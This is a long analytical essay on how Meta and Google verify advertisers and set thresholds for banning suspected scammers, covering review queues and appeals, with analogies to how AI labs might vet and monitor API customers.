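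Police cases measure the harm more directly. Taiwan recorded 186 investment scams a day before December 2024 and 90 a day by the following March, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025). That is a fall of 52%, not the 48% in the headline. Other scams fell by 20% over the same months. If that was the general trend, investment scams ended up about 39% below what the trend would predict. This estimate is rough, because other scams also use ads and the government was fighting investment fraud in several ways at once, but the ministry's scans have no comparison at all.

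Counts that regulators make by searching for ads may also overstate the decline in scams. In Japan, Meta identified the keywords and celebrity names people used to look for scams in its public Ad Library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what looked fraudulent. Staff wrote that they wanted to make such content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. The deletions removed real scam ads, and Stone denied that they were misleading, but they would also make a regulator's search results improve faster than the platform as a whole. Meta later used the tactic in other markets. Reuters did not name Taiwan among them, so the tactic may not have affected the ministry's figures.

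Scammers still try to advertise in Taiwan, where verification is compulsory. Meta said it removed 7.8 million scam ads there between March 2024 and December 2025, according to mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan*, a machine-translated article whose headline overstates the figure a hundredfold. The total had reached 10.9 million by mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Monthly removals therefore rose from roughly 360,000 in the first period to 440,000 in the second. Meta may have become better at catching scam ads, but these figures are not evidence that compulsory verification persuaded many fraudsters to stop trying.

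### Verified and unverified advertisers

Meta's analysts in Taiwan found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted verification details. This doesn't show that verification halves the problem, because before the rules changed, advertisers could largely choose whether to submit their details, and scammers had much more reason to refuse than honest businesses. Unverified advertisers would have produced more problematic advertising even if the check had no effect on anyone.

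Compulsory verification removes advertisers' choice of whether to verify, so the fall of up to 29% in Meta's tests is a rough test of how much selection explains the gap between verified and unverified advertisers. Suppose that problem ads made up 1% of verified advertising and 2% of the rest, and that verified advertisers supplied 55% of revenue, as they did for Meta worldwide in 2024. The overall rate would be 1.45%, and bringing everyone down to the verified rate would cut it by 31%. That is close to the largest fall in Meta's tests, so on these assumptions selection explains very little of the gap.

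I would not put much weight on that match. The 55% is a worldwide figure, "problematic" advertising includes more than scams, and Reuters did not specify whether "twice as much" was a rate or a total. If it was a total, unverified advertisers were responsible for 67% of the problem ads, and excluding them all should have cut the problem by that much. A fall of 29% would then mean that more than half of their bad advertising survived, either because fraudsters passed the check or because others replaced them.

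Under either set of assumptions, verified advertisers still often broke the rules. Overall, 18% of Meta's Taiwanese advertising was in breach, and the first set of assumptions implies a rate of about 12% among verified advertisers.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore first required Meta to check only some sellers and advertisers against government records, in a six-month trial from June 2024. Scam reports from Facebook ads rose by 12% during the trial, while scams on Facebook Marketplace, where people list things for sale, fell by about 55%, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Facebook advertisers must verify identities amidst surge in scam ads* (2025). The government then let Marketplace continue checking only selected sellers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Assessment of Carousell’s and Meta’s Enhanced Verification Measures Under the E-commerce Code* (2025),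 but wanted every Facebook advertiser verified by the end of June 2025.

The 12% rise is weaker evidence against selective checks than it looks. Meta verified only paid advertisers, but The Star's *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end-June* (2025) pointed out that the police figures on scam advertisements also include unpaid posts. Some of the increase may therefore have come from people who never bought an ad. Meta may also have checked the wrong advertisers, but no published breakdown separates the scams by checked and unchecked accounts.

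From 27 May 2025, Meta began to require verification of all advertisers targeting Singapore, even as part of a global campaign, according to Hyde-Carter (2025), in *All Advertisers Delivering Ads to Audiences in Singapore Required to Complete Verification*. That year, scam cases of all kinds fell by 27.6%, from 51,501 to 37,308, and losses fell by 17.9% to S$913.1 million. It was the first recorded annual fall, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). However, scams by people impersonating government officials rose by 123.6%.

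These totals are a poor measure of scam ads because they include scams that begin with a phone call or text message, and Meta's universal checks covered only the last seven months of the year. The police reported a further 14.4% fall in cases for the first half of 2026, which the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) attributes to several measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation.

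One of the orders to Meta came in September 2025, after officials saw more impersonation of government figures on Facebook. This increase is weak evidence that universal verification failed. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025), it ran from June 2024 to June 2025, almost entirely before the universal rule, and involved fake profiles and pages as well as ads.

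Singapore will tighten its rules again on 31 January 2027. A lawyer quoted by Singapore Law Watch argued that platforms should verify advertisers continuously, because an advertiser could lose its licence, change owners or start selling something else after passing verification.

Since 2021, Google has required financial advertisers in the United Kingdom to prove that they are authorised, which means that a regulator has already looked at the business. Google's *Financial Services Verification* sets a similar rule for Singapore, where advertisers must show a licence from the monetary authority, a place on an official list of moneylenders or dealers, or an exemption. Google can also withdraw its approval after a regulator's warning or a direct complaint. A fraudster with a genuine passport would fail these checks unless he also had a licence or could impersonate a firm that did.

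No before-and-after count of British scam ads has come to light. The closest official figure comes from a UK regulator, which found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, more than double the share of all other social platforms combined. That comparison shows little about Google's search ads, and because it covers a single year, it cannot show what changed after 2021.

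### How much Google's coverage explains

Google has gone much further than Meta without waiting for each country to pass a law. It announced in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. In Australia, 98% of the ads people saw that year came from advertisers with verified identities, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*.

Yet Google removed 438.6 million ads in Australia in the same year, for all kinds of violations. Worldwide, it removed 602 million ads for violations closely associated with scams, according to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*. These removals are consistent with the 98% figure, which covers only ads that people saw. Google stopped more than 99% of the ads it blocked or removed before anybody saw them, and an unverified advertiser whose ads never run doesn't affect the figure.

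Google has not published how many of the removed scam ads came from verified advertisers. If nearly all came from the few unverified advertisers, the check separates honest customers from fraudsters very well. If a large share came from verified accounts, Google's other defences are stopping most of the scams. The 99% is a share of only the ads that Google caught. One percent of the 8.3 billion ads it blocked or removed in 2025 would be 83 million, and that excludes the ads it never caught.

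Some evidence suggests that scammers find it harder to advertise on Google than on Meta. In April 2025 Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade, and concluded that it was "easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google". Police in Taiwan counted about 32 takedown requests to Meta for each one to Google in the spring of 2024. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Google also told Taiwanese officials that suspected investment scams had decreased significantly on its platform, where it had introduced real-name checks for investment ads.

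Verification is one plausible reason for the difference, but Meta's review gave none. The two companies also sell different products. Google can show loan ads to people searching for a loan, while Facebook can show investment ads to people who had not thought of investing. Google may also have better fraud detection, or fewer suspicious customers to begin with. The best reading of the comparison is that wide verification coverage is compatible with a lower rate of scams, and that fraudsters notice which platform is easier to exploit.

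### Ads that moved to other countries

Fraudsters who advertise on Meta often target several countries at once. Suppose one has $100 a day to spend in Taiwan and four other places. When Taiwan's rules stop an unverified account from reaching people there, Meta's software can automatically spend the money in the other four, and Meta can still earn the $100.

Meta found in its own experiments that blocking scam ads in one country shifted them to others. A March 2025 document described revenue from blocked Taiwanese ads as "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and added, "This would go for harm as well". Meta recovered much of the revenue it would otherwise have lost. Staff concluded that unless Meta enforced verification globally, it would be moving scams around, and briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point. Reuters could not establish whether he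 ever saw them.

A Reuters reporter found the same difference between countries when placing about $300 worth of ads for an invented scam. Meta's system did not allow the ads to run in Taiwan or Singapore, but the reporter could choose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil, according to Taipei Times (2025).

Because some of the blocked ads were rerouted to other countries, the worldwide fall must have been smaller than the 29% in Taiwan. Reuters did not report what share of the blocked ads reappeared. If Meta's tests compared Taiwan with countries that had no such rule, the rerouted ads would have increased scam ads in those countries, and the comparison would overstate even the local improvement.

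Taiwan's law reduced the scam ads seen by its own residents, for whom its government is responsible. But it made the problem somewhat worse for every other government. Meta's staff expected this and warned that regulators in the newly affected countries were likely to crack down in turn. A country-by-country rollout might therefore end in near-universal coverage, with the last countries to act receiving the worst of the ads in the meantime. Meta's risk-based checks in Thailand, which Hyde-Carter announced in October 2025, would stop the rerouted ads only if their advertisers met Meta's risk criteria.

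Scammers can also change channels without changing country. Meta warned in December 2025 that, as ads became harder to place, groups were moving to private messages in which they pretended to be someone the victim knew. A Meta presentation in December 2024 had already estimated that users faced 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid ad, on top of 15 billion scam ads. In one week in spring 2025, months after Taiwan's rules took effect, nearly 93% of the scams that officials confirmed through the public reporting portal came from Meta's platforms, according to Taiwan News, but verifying advertisers does not prevent the scams that were not ads.

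### If only some labs checked their customers

The AI equivalent would be OpenAI and Anthropic verifying every API customer while some of their competitors did not. Rejected customers could go to those competitors, which would end up with a worse mix of customers, much like the countries that received Taiwan's rerouted ads. Rejected customers could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers could check who those customers are, but when customers run a model on their own computers, there may be no company able to verify their identity.

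Moving would take more effort for a refused API customer than for a blocked advertiser. Meta's software sent the blocked ads elsewhere automatically, while the API customer would have to find another model, adapt their software to it and perhaps rent computers to run it on. This would put off some people, probably the less skilled ones, but would be only a nuisance to a well-organised criminal group.

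How much harm vetting prevents would then depend on how much worse the alternative is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that checks turn away 29 of every 100 malicious customers, a figure borrowed from Meta's best result. Total harm would fall by about 6% (29% × 0.2) if the best open-weight model is 80% as useful to them, and by about 23% if it is 20% as useful. Vetting therefore prevents the most harm when it covers abilities that nobody else offers, and it prevents less as other models catch up. It would accomplish little for everyday uses such as writing scam messages, where weaker models may do nearly as well.

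Partial vetting also looks worse for AI than for ads. Taiwan could protect its own residents because the ads it blocked had to be shown somewhere else. With AI, an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another and keep targeting the same victims. The first lab would have fewer malicious customers, but the victims would be no safer unless the replacement model was less useful for the attack.

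The lab would also be unable to monitor the customer. While a fraudster uses its API, the lab can read the requests, notice a pattern and close the account or tell the police. If the fraudster switches to a downloaded model, there may be nobody watching. For minor abuse that an open-weight model could assist just as well, a lab might do better to accept some suspicious customers and monitor them closely than to reject them all at sign-up.

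## Fraud scores and the threshold for a ban

A company that admits suspicious customers and watches them has to choose a fraud score at which to ban them. Meta reportedly sets its threshold at 95%. Whether that is sensible depends on how much damage is done by banning a legitimate customer compared with keeping a fraudulent one. For a lab worried about rare but severe misuse, the right threshold can be 1% or lower.

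### From signals to a probability

Google's systems consider an advertiser's account age, behavior and campaign patterns, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026). Signals during account setup include business impersonation and illegitimate payment details, according to Google's *Ads Safety Report* (2025). A single signal is seldom enough, because a bank and a fraudster impersonating it can run almost identical ads. PPC Land points to payment history and domain age as ways to tell them apart. Keerat Sharma, Google's vice president of ads privacy and safety, said that the company infers intent from "the combination of everything that we know about the advertiser", according to AFP's *Google says AI helped it thwart billions of 'bad ads'* (2026).

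Neither Google nor Meta publishes its formula, but the basic arithmetic is simple. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new accounts belong to fraudsters, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 9. A new advertiser then pays with a card from a suspended account, which fraudsters in past cases were 20 times as likely to do as honest advertisers. The odds become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. The account is also one day old, which is three times as common among fraudsters, so the probability rises to 87%. If the advertiser then changes its landing page right after review, which is five times as common among fraudsters, the probability reaches 97%.

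Multiplying like this is correct only if the signals are independent. Fraudsters who open new accounts also tend to build new websites, so counting both signals in full would overstate the odds of fraud. Real systems learn from past accounts which combinations of signals are associated with fraud.

If a score of 95% is accurate, about 95 of every 100 accounts with that score are fraudulent. A platform can check this only against cases it has already settled under its own rules. According to the Reuters series that The Pulitzer Prizes republished, in April 2025 Meta staff found $250,000 of crypto scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that existing policies would not flag it. Meta said it removed the ads for other reasons. A scoring system trained on those policies would probably have learned to treat such an account as acceptable.

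### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the probability that an account is fraudulent, L the cost of wrongly banning a good customer and H the cost of keeping a bad one. If the platform bans the account, there is a 1 − p chance that the customer was honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it keeps the account, the expected cost is pH. Banning is the cheaper choice when

pH > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(L + H).

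If the two mistakes cost the same, the platform should ban anyone who is more likely than not to be a fraudster. Other ratios move the threshold a long way:

| Relative costs | Ban when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| A wrongful ban costs 19 times as much (L = 19H) | 95% |
| Equal costs (L = H) | 50% |
| Keeping a bad customer costs 99 times as much (H = 99L) | 1% |
| Keeping a bad customer costs 9,999 times as much (H = 9,999L) | 0.01% |

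Meta's 95% threshold implies that banning one honest advertiser is as bad as keeping 19 fraudsters. Reuters did not report how Meta chose the figure, and it may just be a convenient round number. But the company acts as if it held that view. If 100 advertisers each score 94%, Meta keeps all of them, and about 94 are fraudsters.

That is hard to justify if victims' losses count. A fraudster who spends $1,000 on ads has to take more than $1,000 from victims, or the scam loses money. H is then at least $1,000, so L would have to be at least $19,000, which is a lot for Meta and an honest shop to lose together from banning a shop that spends $1,000 on ads. Meta could reply that it will probably catch the fraudster within weeks, while a banned shop might lose years of sales. That would narrow the gap, though it depends on Meta catching fraudsters quickly. If Meta counts only its own money, the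 95% threshold is much easier to explain, because fraudsters it doesn't ban keep paying for ads.

In May 2026 Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta over scam ads. The county's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that Meta can raise the threshold for a ban to smooth its earnings or hit revenue targets. The claim is made "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Whether or not Meta has done it, a company could raise revenue this way without changing any written rule about scams.

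On 3 December, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the probability (p) or severity (H) of scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also found that Meta had not adopted measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in large numbers, often automatically. Meta can still contest the findings.

### Rare abuse and false alarms

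The probability that a flagged customer is malicious depends heavily on how common malicious customers are. Suppose a lab has a million customers, 100 of them malicious, and its test catches 99% of malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The test flags 99 malicious customers and 9,999 honest ones, so only about 1% of the 10,098 flagged customers are malicious.

The same test would do far better on an ad platform where fraud is common. If 10% of advertisers were fraudsters, 92% of those it flagged would be guilty. If 70% were fraudsters, the highest share consistent with Meta's 2022 analysis of new advertisers, 99.6% of those flagged would be guilty. A lab that copied an ad platform's fraud detector, with the same error rates, could therefore accuse mostly innocent people.

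Scoring customers repeatedly makes this worse. If the lab ran its test every month and the errors were independent, it would flag about 11% of honest customers at least once within a year. In practice the test would probably flag the same honest customers month after month, because their work looks suspicious. For example, a security firm that tests its clients' networks regularly sends the kind of requests an attacker would send.

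### Strikes

Ad platforms also count violations, or "strikes". A small advertiser had to be flagged for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, according to a 2024 document in the Reuters series. Some big spenders, which Meta calls "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. According to Santa Clara County, The Wall Street Journal saw a 2024 document with a threshold of eight to 32 automated strikes, or four to 16 when Meta employees escalated the problem.

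Waiting for several strikes makes sense if each one is weak evidence. Suppose that 1% of advertisers are fraudsters and that a fraudster is three times as likely as an honest advertiser to get a strike. The probability of fraud is then 3% after one strike, 45% after four and 98.5% after eight. If an employee's escalation is better evidence, say ten times as likely for a fraudster, four such strikes are enough to reach 99%. Meta's practice of halving the limit when staff escalate a case is consistent with this reasoning.

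But the calculation assumes that each strike is a separate piece of evidence. Software that misreads one honest ad will probably misread seven copies of it, so eight strikes could come from one mistake. When the advertiser is a fraudster, people may have already seen the ad behind each strike, so a threshold of eight may let a good deal of fraud through even if it is a reasonable standard of proof.

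The limit of 500 strikes is harder to defend. A company that runs a million ads will collect some strikes by accident, and 500 would be only 0.05% of its ads, but the same number would be half the ads of a company that runs 1,000. A limit based on the share of ads that break the rules would distinguish the two. According to Reuters, though, the more lenient treatment is for bigger spenders, and a company can spend a lot on a few ads. Beijing Tengze broke the rules with more than half its ads, and Meta charged it more instead of banning it.

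### Penalty bids

The effect of a penalty bid depends on what rivals offer. Suppose a suspect bids $10 to show an ad and the only rival bids $6. If we ignore the other factors in Meta's auction and assume the winner pays the runner-up's bid, then without a penalty the suspect wins and pays $6.

Now suppose Meta multiplies the suspect's bid by 0.7. The $10 bid counts as $7, which still beats $6, but the suspect must pay $6 ÷ 0.7, or $8.57, to match the rival. The user sees the same ad, and the suspect pays Meta $2.57 (43%) more.

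A suspect who bids only $8 loses because that bid counts as $5.60. The rival wins and pays $5.60, 40 cents less than Meta would have earned without the penalty. Whether penalty bids make or lose money for Meta therefore depends on how many suspects drop out and how many pay the higher price. Meta would have needed a multiplier below 0.6 to keep the $10 bidder out.

Meta has not disclosed the size of its penalties or how it applies them. It might subtract an amount from the bid instead. Santa Clara County says the auction adds a dollar value for quality to each bid, so a $2 bid with a quality value of $2 beats a $3 bid with a quality value of 50 cents. Subtracting $3 from the suspect's $10 bid would also leave $7, but the suspect would then pay $9.

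Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that the penalties were meant to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that tests in the months after Meta introduced them showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in total ad revenue. The fall in revenue is some evidence against the idea that Meta designed the penalties to earn more from fraud. But Stone did not give the size of either decline, and user reports are an imperfect measure, since victims who never realise that an ad was a scam don't report it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% worldwide over 18 months, but Meta was using several other measures in that period.

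*Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal* (Uren, 2025), from a cybersecurity newsletter carried by the legal site Lawfare, argues that the penalties are as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to deter scammers, since "a scammer's penalty is Meta's profit". Santa Clara County argues that Meta should reject ads it has identified as likely scams. That would be right for an advertiser with a score of 94%, unless wrongful bans do great harm. Rejecting advertisers with a score of 55% would turn away nearly as many honest advertisers as fraudsters, so the county's argument is weaker at that score.

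Penalty bids also remove the advertisers who can least afford to pay, and these may be honest. A shop that buys a lamp for $35 and sells it for $50 can spend at most $15 on advertising for each sale. A fraudster who takes the $50 and never ships a lamp can spend almost all of it. If Meta wrongly suspects the shop, a 43% higher price could drive it out of the auction while the fraudster keeps bidding. The penalty works best against scams that barely make money, and those are probably not the ones that take the most from victims.

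### Google's suspensions in 2024 and 2025

Google reports far more about its enforcement than about its thresholds. PPC Land gives the number of suspended advertiser accounts as 12.7 million in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025. Google's annual reports for the last two years, including Google's *Ads Safety Report* (2026), also separate out the violations that it considers most closely associated with scams:

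| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts suspended | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |
| Scam-linked accounts | over 5 million (13%) | 4 million (16%) |
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Scam-linked ads | 415 million (8%) | 602 million (7%) |

The vast majority of the accounts suspended in 2024 never showed an ad. More than 700,000 of these suspensions were for ads that impersonated public figures, often with AI-generated images or audio. Reports of such ads fell by 90% (Rodriguez 2025, *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI*). This drop is better evidence of success than the number of suspensions, because it is at least an attempt to measure what users still saw.

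In November 2025 Google announced that it had cut incorrect suspensions by over 80%. Google's *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* doesn't give the number of wrongful suspensions before or after, so the fall could be from a million to 200,000 or from 10,000 to 2,000. It also describes legitimate advertisers whom Google suspended by mistake and others who lost their accounts after breaking a rule by accident. It isn't clear whether the 80% includes both groups.

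According to PPC Land, Google attributes the drop in total suspensions to greater precision. Fewer mistakes can't be the main reason unless Google had been making a very large number of them. Suspensions fell by 14.3 million, and an 80% cut in wrongful suspensions would account for the whole drop only if about 17.9 million of the 2024 suspensions, or 46%, had been wrong. If 1% were wrong, the cut would explain only about 300,000 of the drop.

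A more plausible explanation is that Google now blocks more individual ads and closes fewer accounts. Sharma partly credited enforcement "at a more granular level" for the fall in wrongful suspensions, according to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*. The number of blocked ads for each suspended account rose from about 130 to 333, which fits this explanation, but the rise could also be due to fraudsters using AI to produce more ads per account.

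These counts can't show whether Google has become better at telling honest advertisers from fraudsters, because raising the ban threshold would also reduce wrongful suspensions while missing more fraud. Outsiders could distinguish the two only if Google published an estimate of how many fraudsters it missed. The 20% drop in scam-linked suspensions could mean that fewer fraudsters tried, that more got through or that Google blocked their ads without closing their accounts. The number of suspended accounts also doesn't measure the number of fraudsters, since one group can open thousands of accounts.

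The 80% also doesn't cover mistakes about individual ads. Some British and American advertisers have recently received bulk notices of disapproved ads but found no violation, according to Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads* (2026). If Google has moved its enforcement from accounts to ads, some of its mistakes may now involve ads rather than accounts.

Meta's totals have similar limits. When Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026 over its alleged tolerance of scam ads, Stone called the suit "unfounded" and pointed to more than 159 million scam ads that the company had removed (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). That number isn't comparable to Meta's estimate of 15 billion scam ads a day, which counts every view of an ad, so a single ad could add a million to the estimate before Meta removed it.

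### Which threshold suits a lab

A lab may most fear a customer who uses its model to attack a hospital network or develop a weapon. Such customers are presumably very rare, and the harm H from each is very large. If H is 99 times L, the lab should ban anyone with a probability above 1%. A flagged customer in the base-rate example had a probability of 0.98%, just too low to justify a ban. Banning all 10,098 flagged customers would cause 9,999L in losses from wrongful bans, while leaving them alone would cause 99 × 99L, or 9,801L, in harm.

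Both options are bad, but the lab could instead let flagged customers use only a weaker model, much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falls back to one for some requests. If this prevents 90% of the harm and causes an honest customer a tenth of the loss that a ban would, the total is 980L in remaining harm plus 1,000L in inconvenience, or about a fifth of the total for either other option. On these assumptions, the weaker model is the best choice for probabilities between about 0.1% and 8%, and a ban is best above that.

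The advantage shrinks if the weaker model is nearly as useful to an attacker. If switching to it prevents only 20% of the harm, the total cost rises to about 8,800L, barely better than a ban. A lab would need to test how much the weaker model helps with the specific harm it fears, rather than rely on a general benchmark score.

A second, independent test as accurate as the first would raise the probability that a flagged customer is malicious from 1% to about 50%, because 98 malicious customers and about 100 honest ones would be flagged twice. Independence is hard to achieve, because a second piece of software that looks at the same requests would tend to make the same mistakes. A person could get new information by asking the customer about the project or calling the company it claims to work for. At 15 minutes each, 10,098 cases would take about 2,500 hours, or a little over a year of one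 person's work. The lab could restrict customers to the weaker model while they wait. Meta, by contrast, left some flagged ads running during review.

For the most dangerous capabilities, H might be 9,999 times L, which puts the ban threshold at 0.01%. An ordinary customer in the example has that probability of being malicious before any test. The lab should therefore withhold the capability by default and give it to customers who supply evidence that they are safer than average. Although the test was poor at identifying malicious customers, passing it is quite good evidence of safety. It misses only one of the 100 malicious customers, so a customer who passes has about a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious.

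All of this depends on numbers that no lab knows well. Google and Meta can train their systems on millions of confirmed violations, while a lab may have few or no confirmed cases of severe misuse. Its estimate of the chance that a customer will commit severe misuse is therefore closer to an informed guess than a measured frequency, and the difference between 0.1% and 1% could decide whether the lab bans the customer. This uncertainty is another reason to prefer responses that the lab can easily reverse.

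The threshold should also vary with the capability. If a customer has a 1% chance of being malicious, the lab can reasonably let them draft marketing copy but restrict their use of the model to find security holes, without closing the account. The lab should avoid the incentive that Uren criticised in Meta's penalty bids. If it charges a suspicious customer the weaker model's lower price, it earns less from them and has no financial reason to keep them under suspicion.

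## Review queues, user reports and appeals

After software flags an ad, a human reviewer may check the ad, the page it links to and the advertiser's history against the platform's written rules, then either clear the ad or take it down. Reviewers can check things that software may miss, such as whether a shop exists. But they are slow, so the platform has to decide whether the ad keeps running while it waits for review. When the wait is long, that decision matters more than how often the reviewer is right.

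### Flagged ads that stayed live

Meta has treated flagged ads differently depending on the advertiser. Its systems often stopped ordinary advertisers' ads as soon as software flagged them, as a Reuters reporter confirmed in an early test. Ads from its large Chinese agency partners had a protection called "mistake prevention", according to a Reuters series. Those ads stayed live until a person had also reviewed them, which could take days when staff were busy or never happen. According to an internal document, the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

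Suppose a flagged ad keeps running while it waits three days for review, and reaches 100,000 new people a day. By the time a reviewer decides, 300,000 people have seen it, and even a correct decision can't undo that.

The table shows how many times people would see the scams among 100 such ads, assuming that 60 are scams and each ad would run for ten days if nobody stopped it.

| Default during the three-day wait | Reviewer always right | Reviewer right 90% of the time |
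|---|---|---|
| Ads keep running | 18 million | 22.2 million |
| Ads stop | 0 | 4.2 million |

When reviews are slow, a fallible reviewer who pauses ads until a decision does much better than a perfect one who lets them run in the meantime. If reviews took an hour, few people would see a scam before the decision, and the reviewer's mistakes would cause most of the harm. In this example, whether ads run during review starts to matter more than the reviewer's accuracy once the wait exceeds about 22 hours.

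Stopping ads also hurts honest advertisers, whose 40 ads lose 12 million views between them. An agency with hundreds of honest clients could lose a lot of business this way, which is presumably what Meta wanted to prevent. But that is a better reason to review partners' ads first than to leave them up indefinitely. Meta could also have limited how many people saw a flagged ad. With a cap of 1,000 views a day, the ad in the example would have reached 3,000 people instead of 300,000.

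### When flags rise and staff do not

Under Little's law, the average number of items waiting in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average wait. If software flags 10,000 ads a day and each waits three days for review, 30,000 ads are waiting at any time. A manager can also divide the length of the queue by the arrival rate to find the average wait.

The law describes a stable queue, so it doesn't cover what happens when reviewers can't keep up. If flags rise 20%, to 12,000 a day, while reviewers still clear 10,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 ads a day and reaches 90,000 after a month. If reviewers take ads in order, a newly flagged ad then waits nine days, three times as long as before. An ad that stays live during that wait reaches 900,000 people.

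The wait for review will keep growing until the software flags fewer ads, the company hires more reviewers or the reviewers skip some cases. Raising the score at which the software flags an ad would shorten the queue, but more scams would escape review. Changing the review order could reduce harm without hiring reviewers or flagging fewer ads. An ad with a 90% chance of being a scam and 100 views a day exposes 90 people a day to fraud on average, while one with a 30% chance and 100,000 views exposes 30,000. The reviewer should look at the second ad first, even though it is probably honest.

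Google has tried to eliminate the wait for ad review, and by the end of 2025 it was reviewing most new responsive search ads at the moment of submission, according to PPC Land. Google's software assembles these ads from an advertiser's headlines and descriptions. The company wants its staff to concentrate on cases that need human judgement. Instant review leaves no period in which a flagged ad can run, but software makes most of the decisions alone, so the quality of appeals matters more.

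### What Meta did with reports from users and police

Users see scams that software misses, but Meta made little use of their reports. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Staff hoped to reduce that to no more than 75%. These reports were about messages, so the rate for scam ads may have been different. The estimate also leaves out invalid reports, which someone would have had to read to find the valid ones.

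In one case, Meta failed a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter after a hacker took over her Facebook account and used it to promote a crypto scam. She repeatedly reported the account and asked friends to do the same, and she estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports. After about a month, a former army officer who knew her told her he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline.

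If each report had an independent 4% chance of success, there would have been a 98% chance that at least one of 100 reports succeeded. Journalists chose this case because it went badly, so we can't infer from it what usually happens. But it suggests that the outcomes of repeated reports are not independent. If software or a rule rejects the first report, it will probably reject the next 50 for the same reason.

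Meta sometimes failed to act even when its own staff had singled out an account. In early 2025 an employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them.

This record also makes it harder to interpret the fall in user reports that Meta cites as progress. People who find that nobody acts on their reports may stop sending them, so reports could fall even if scams do not.

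A reviewer can also follow the rules correctly and still leave a scam in place. Meta found that only 23% of the 146 scam examples from Singapore's police broke its rules, so a reviewer who applied those rules perfectly would have left about 112 of them up. A Meta presentation described the other 77%, which included offers of 80% off a designer fashion brand, as violating "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

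There is a case for enforcing the letter of a rule. Some shops do hold clearance sales at 80% off, and reviewers told to enforce the spirit of the rule would disagree with one another and reject more honest ads. This argument is weaker for the fake job ads in the same sample, because a reviewer could have asked the companies the advertisers were impersonating. The police chose the examples, so the 23% is not an estimate of the share of scams that Meta's rules cover in general.

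### Legitimate customers locked out

Appeals let a platform correct its mistake when it blocks an honest customer. Google said in November 2025 that it was resolving 99% of advertiser appeals within 24 hours and that resolution had become 70% faster. According to PPC Land, appeals had previously taken days or weeks, and businesses had no active campaigns while they waited. A short wait makes a wrongful suspension much less damaging. But a company can also resolve appeals quickly by rejecting them, and Google did not say how many it granted.

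On 28 November 2026 the programmer Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had banned his account. He had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding app (Sharma, *A Google account ban just went viral*, 2026). Google had told him that a bot had created or used the account alongside several others (TechSpot, *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned*, 2026). Millions of people saw the post, and Google restored the account within a day. It said the ban was its own mistake, caused by automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, and was unrelated to his use of AI.

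Dunnagan's one-day wait is a poor guide to how long others will wait, because he had a viral post and a reply from somebody at Google DeepMind, while most people in his position have only an appeal form. Google also said it would let more people resolve suspensions themselves with a code sent by text message. This should shorten the queue, because those cases no longer need a reviewer. A code is a sensible test of whether a hijacker has taken over an account, but it would do little against suspected fraud, because fraudsters can also receive text messages.

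Ed Andersen, another developer, complained the same weekend that Google froze his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone, which stopped his income from ads on websites and on his YouTube channel. He argued that Google should block individual services instead of letting a block on one spread to others. Google says that this is already its standard approach for people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity, and that it warns them first. A block confined to one service does less harm when it is wrong, so a company can justify imposing it on weaker evidence.

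### Holding an API customer's access during review

A lab that flags an API customer also has to decide whether to put the customer's access on hold by default. Suppose a wrongful hold costs an honest customer $1,000 a day and a malicious customer with access does $500,000 of harm a day. By the same formula as for a ban, a hold has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of malice is above about 0.2%.

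The length of the review wouldn't affect that comparison if both harms grew in proportion to it, but in practice neither does. An attacker may get everything they need from the model on the first day, and unlike an ad, an answer can't be taken down afterwards. An honest software firm might survive a day's outage but lose its clients after a week. These are reasons to suspend access immediately and review the case quickly.

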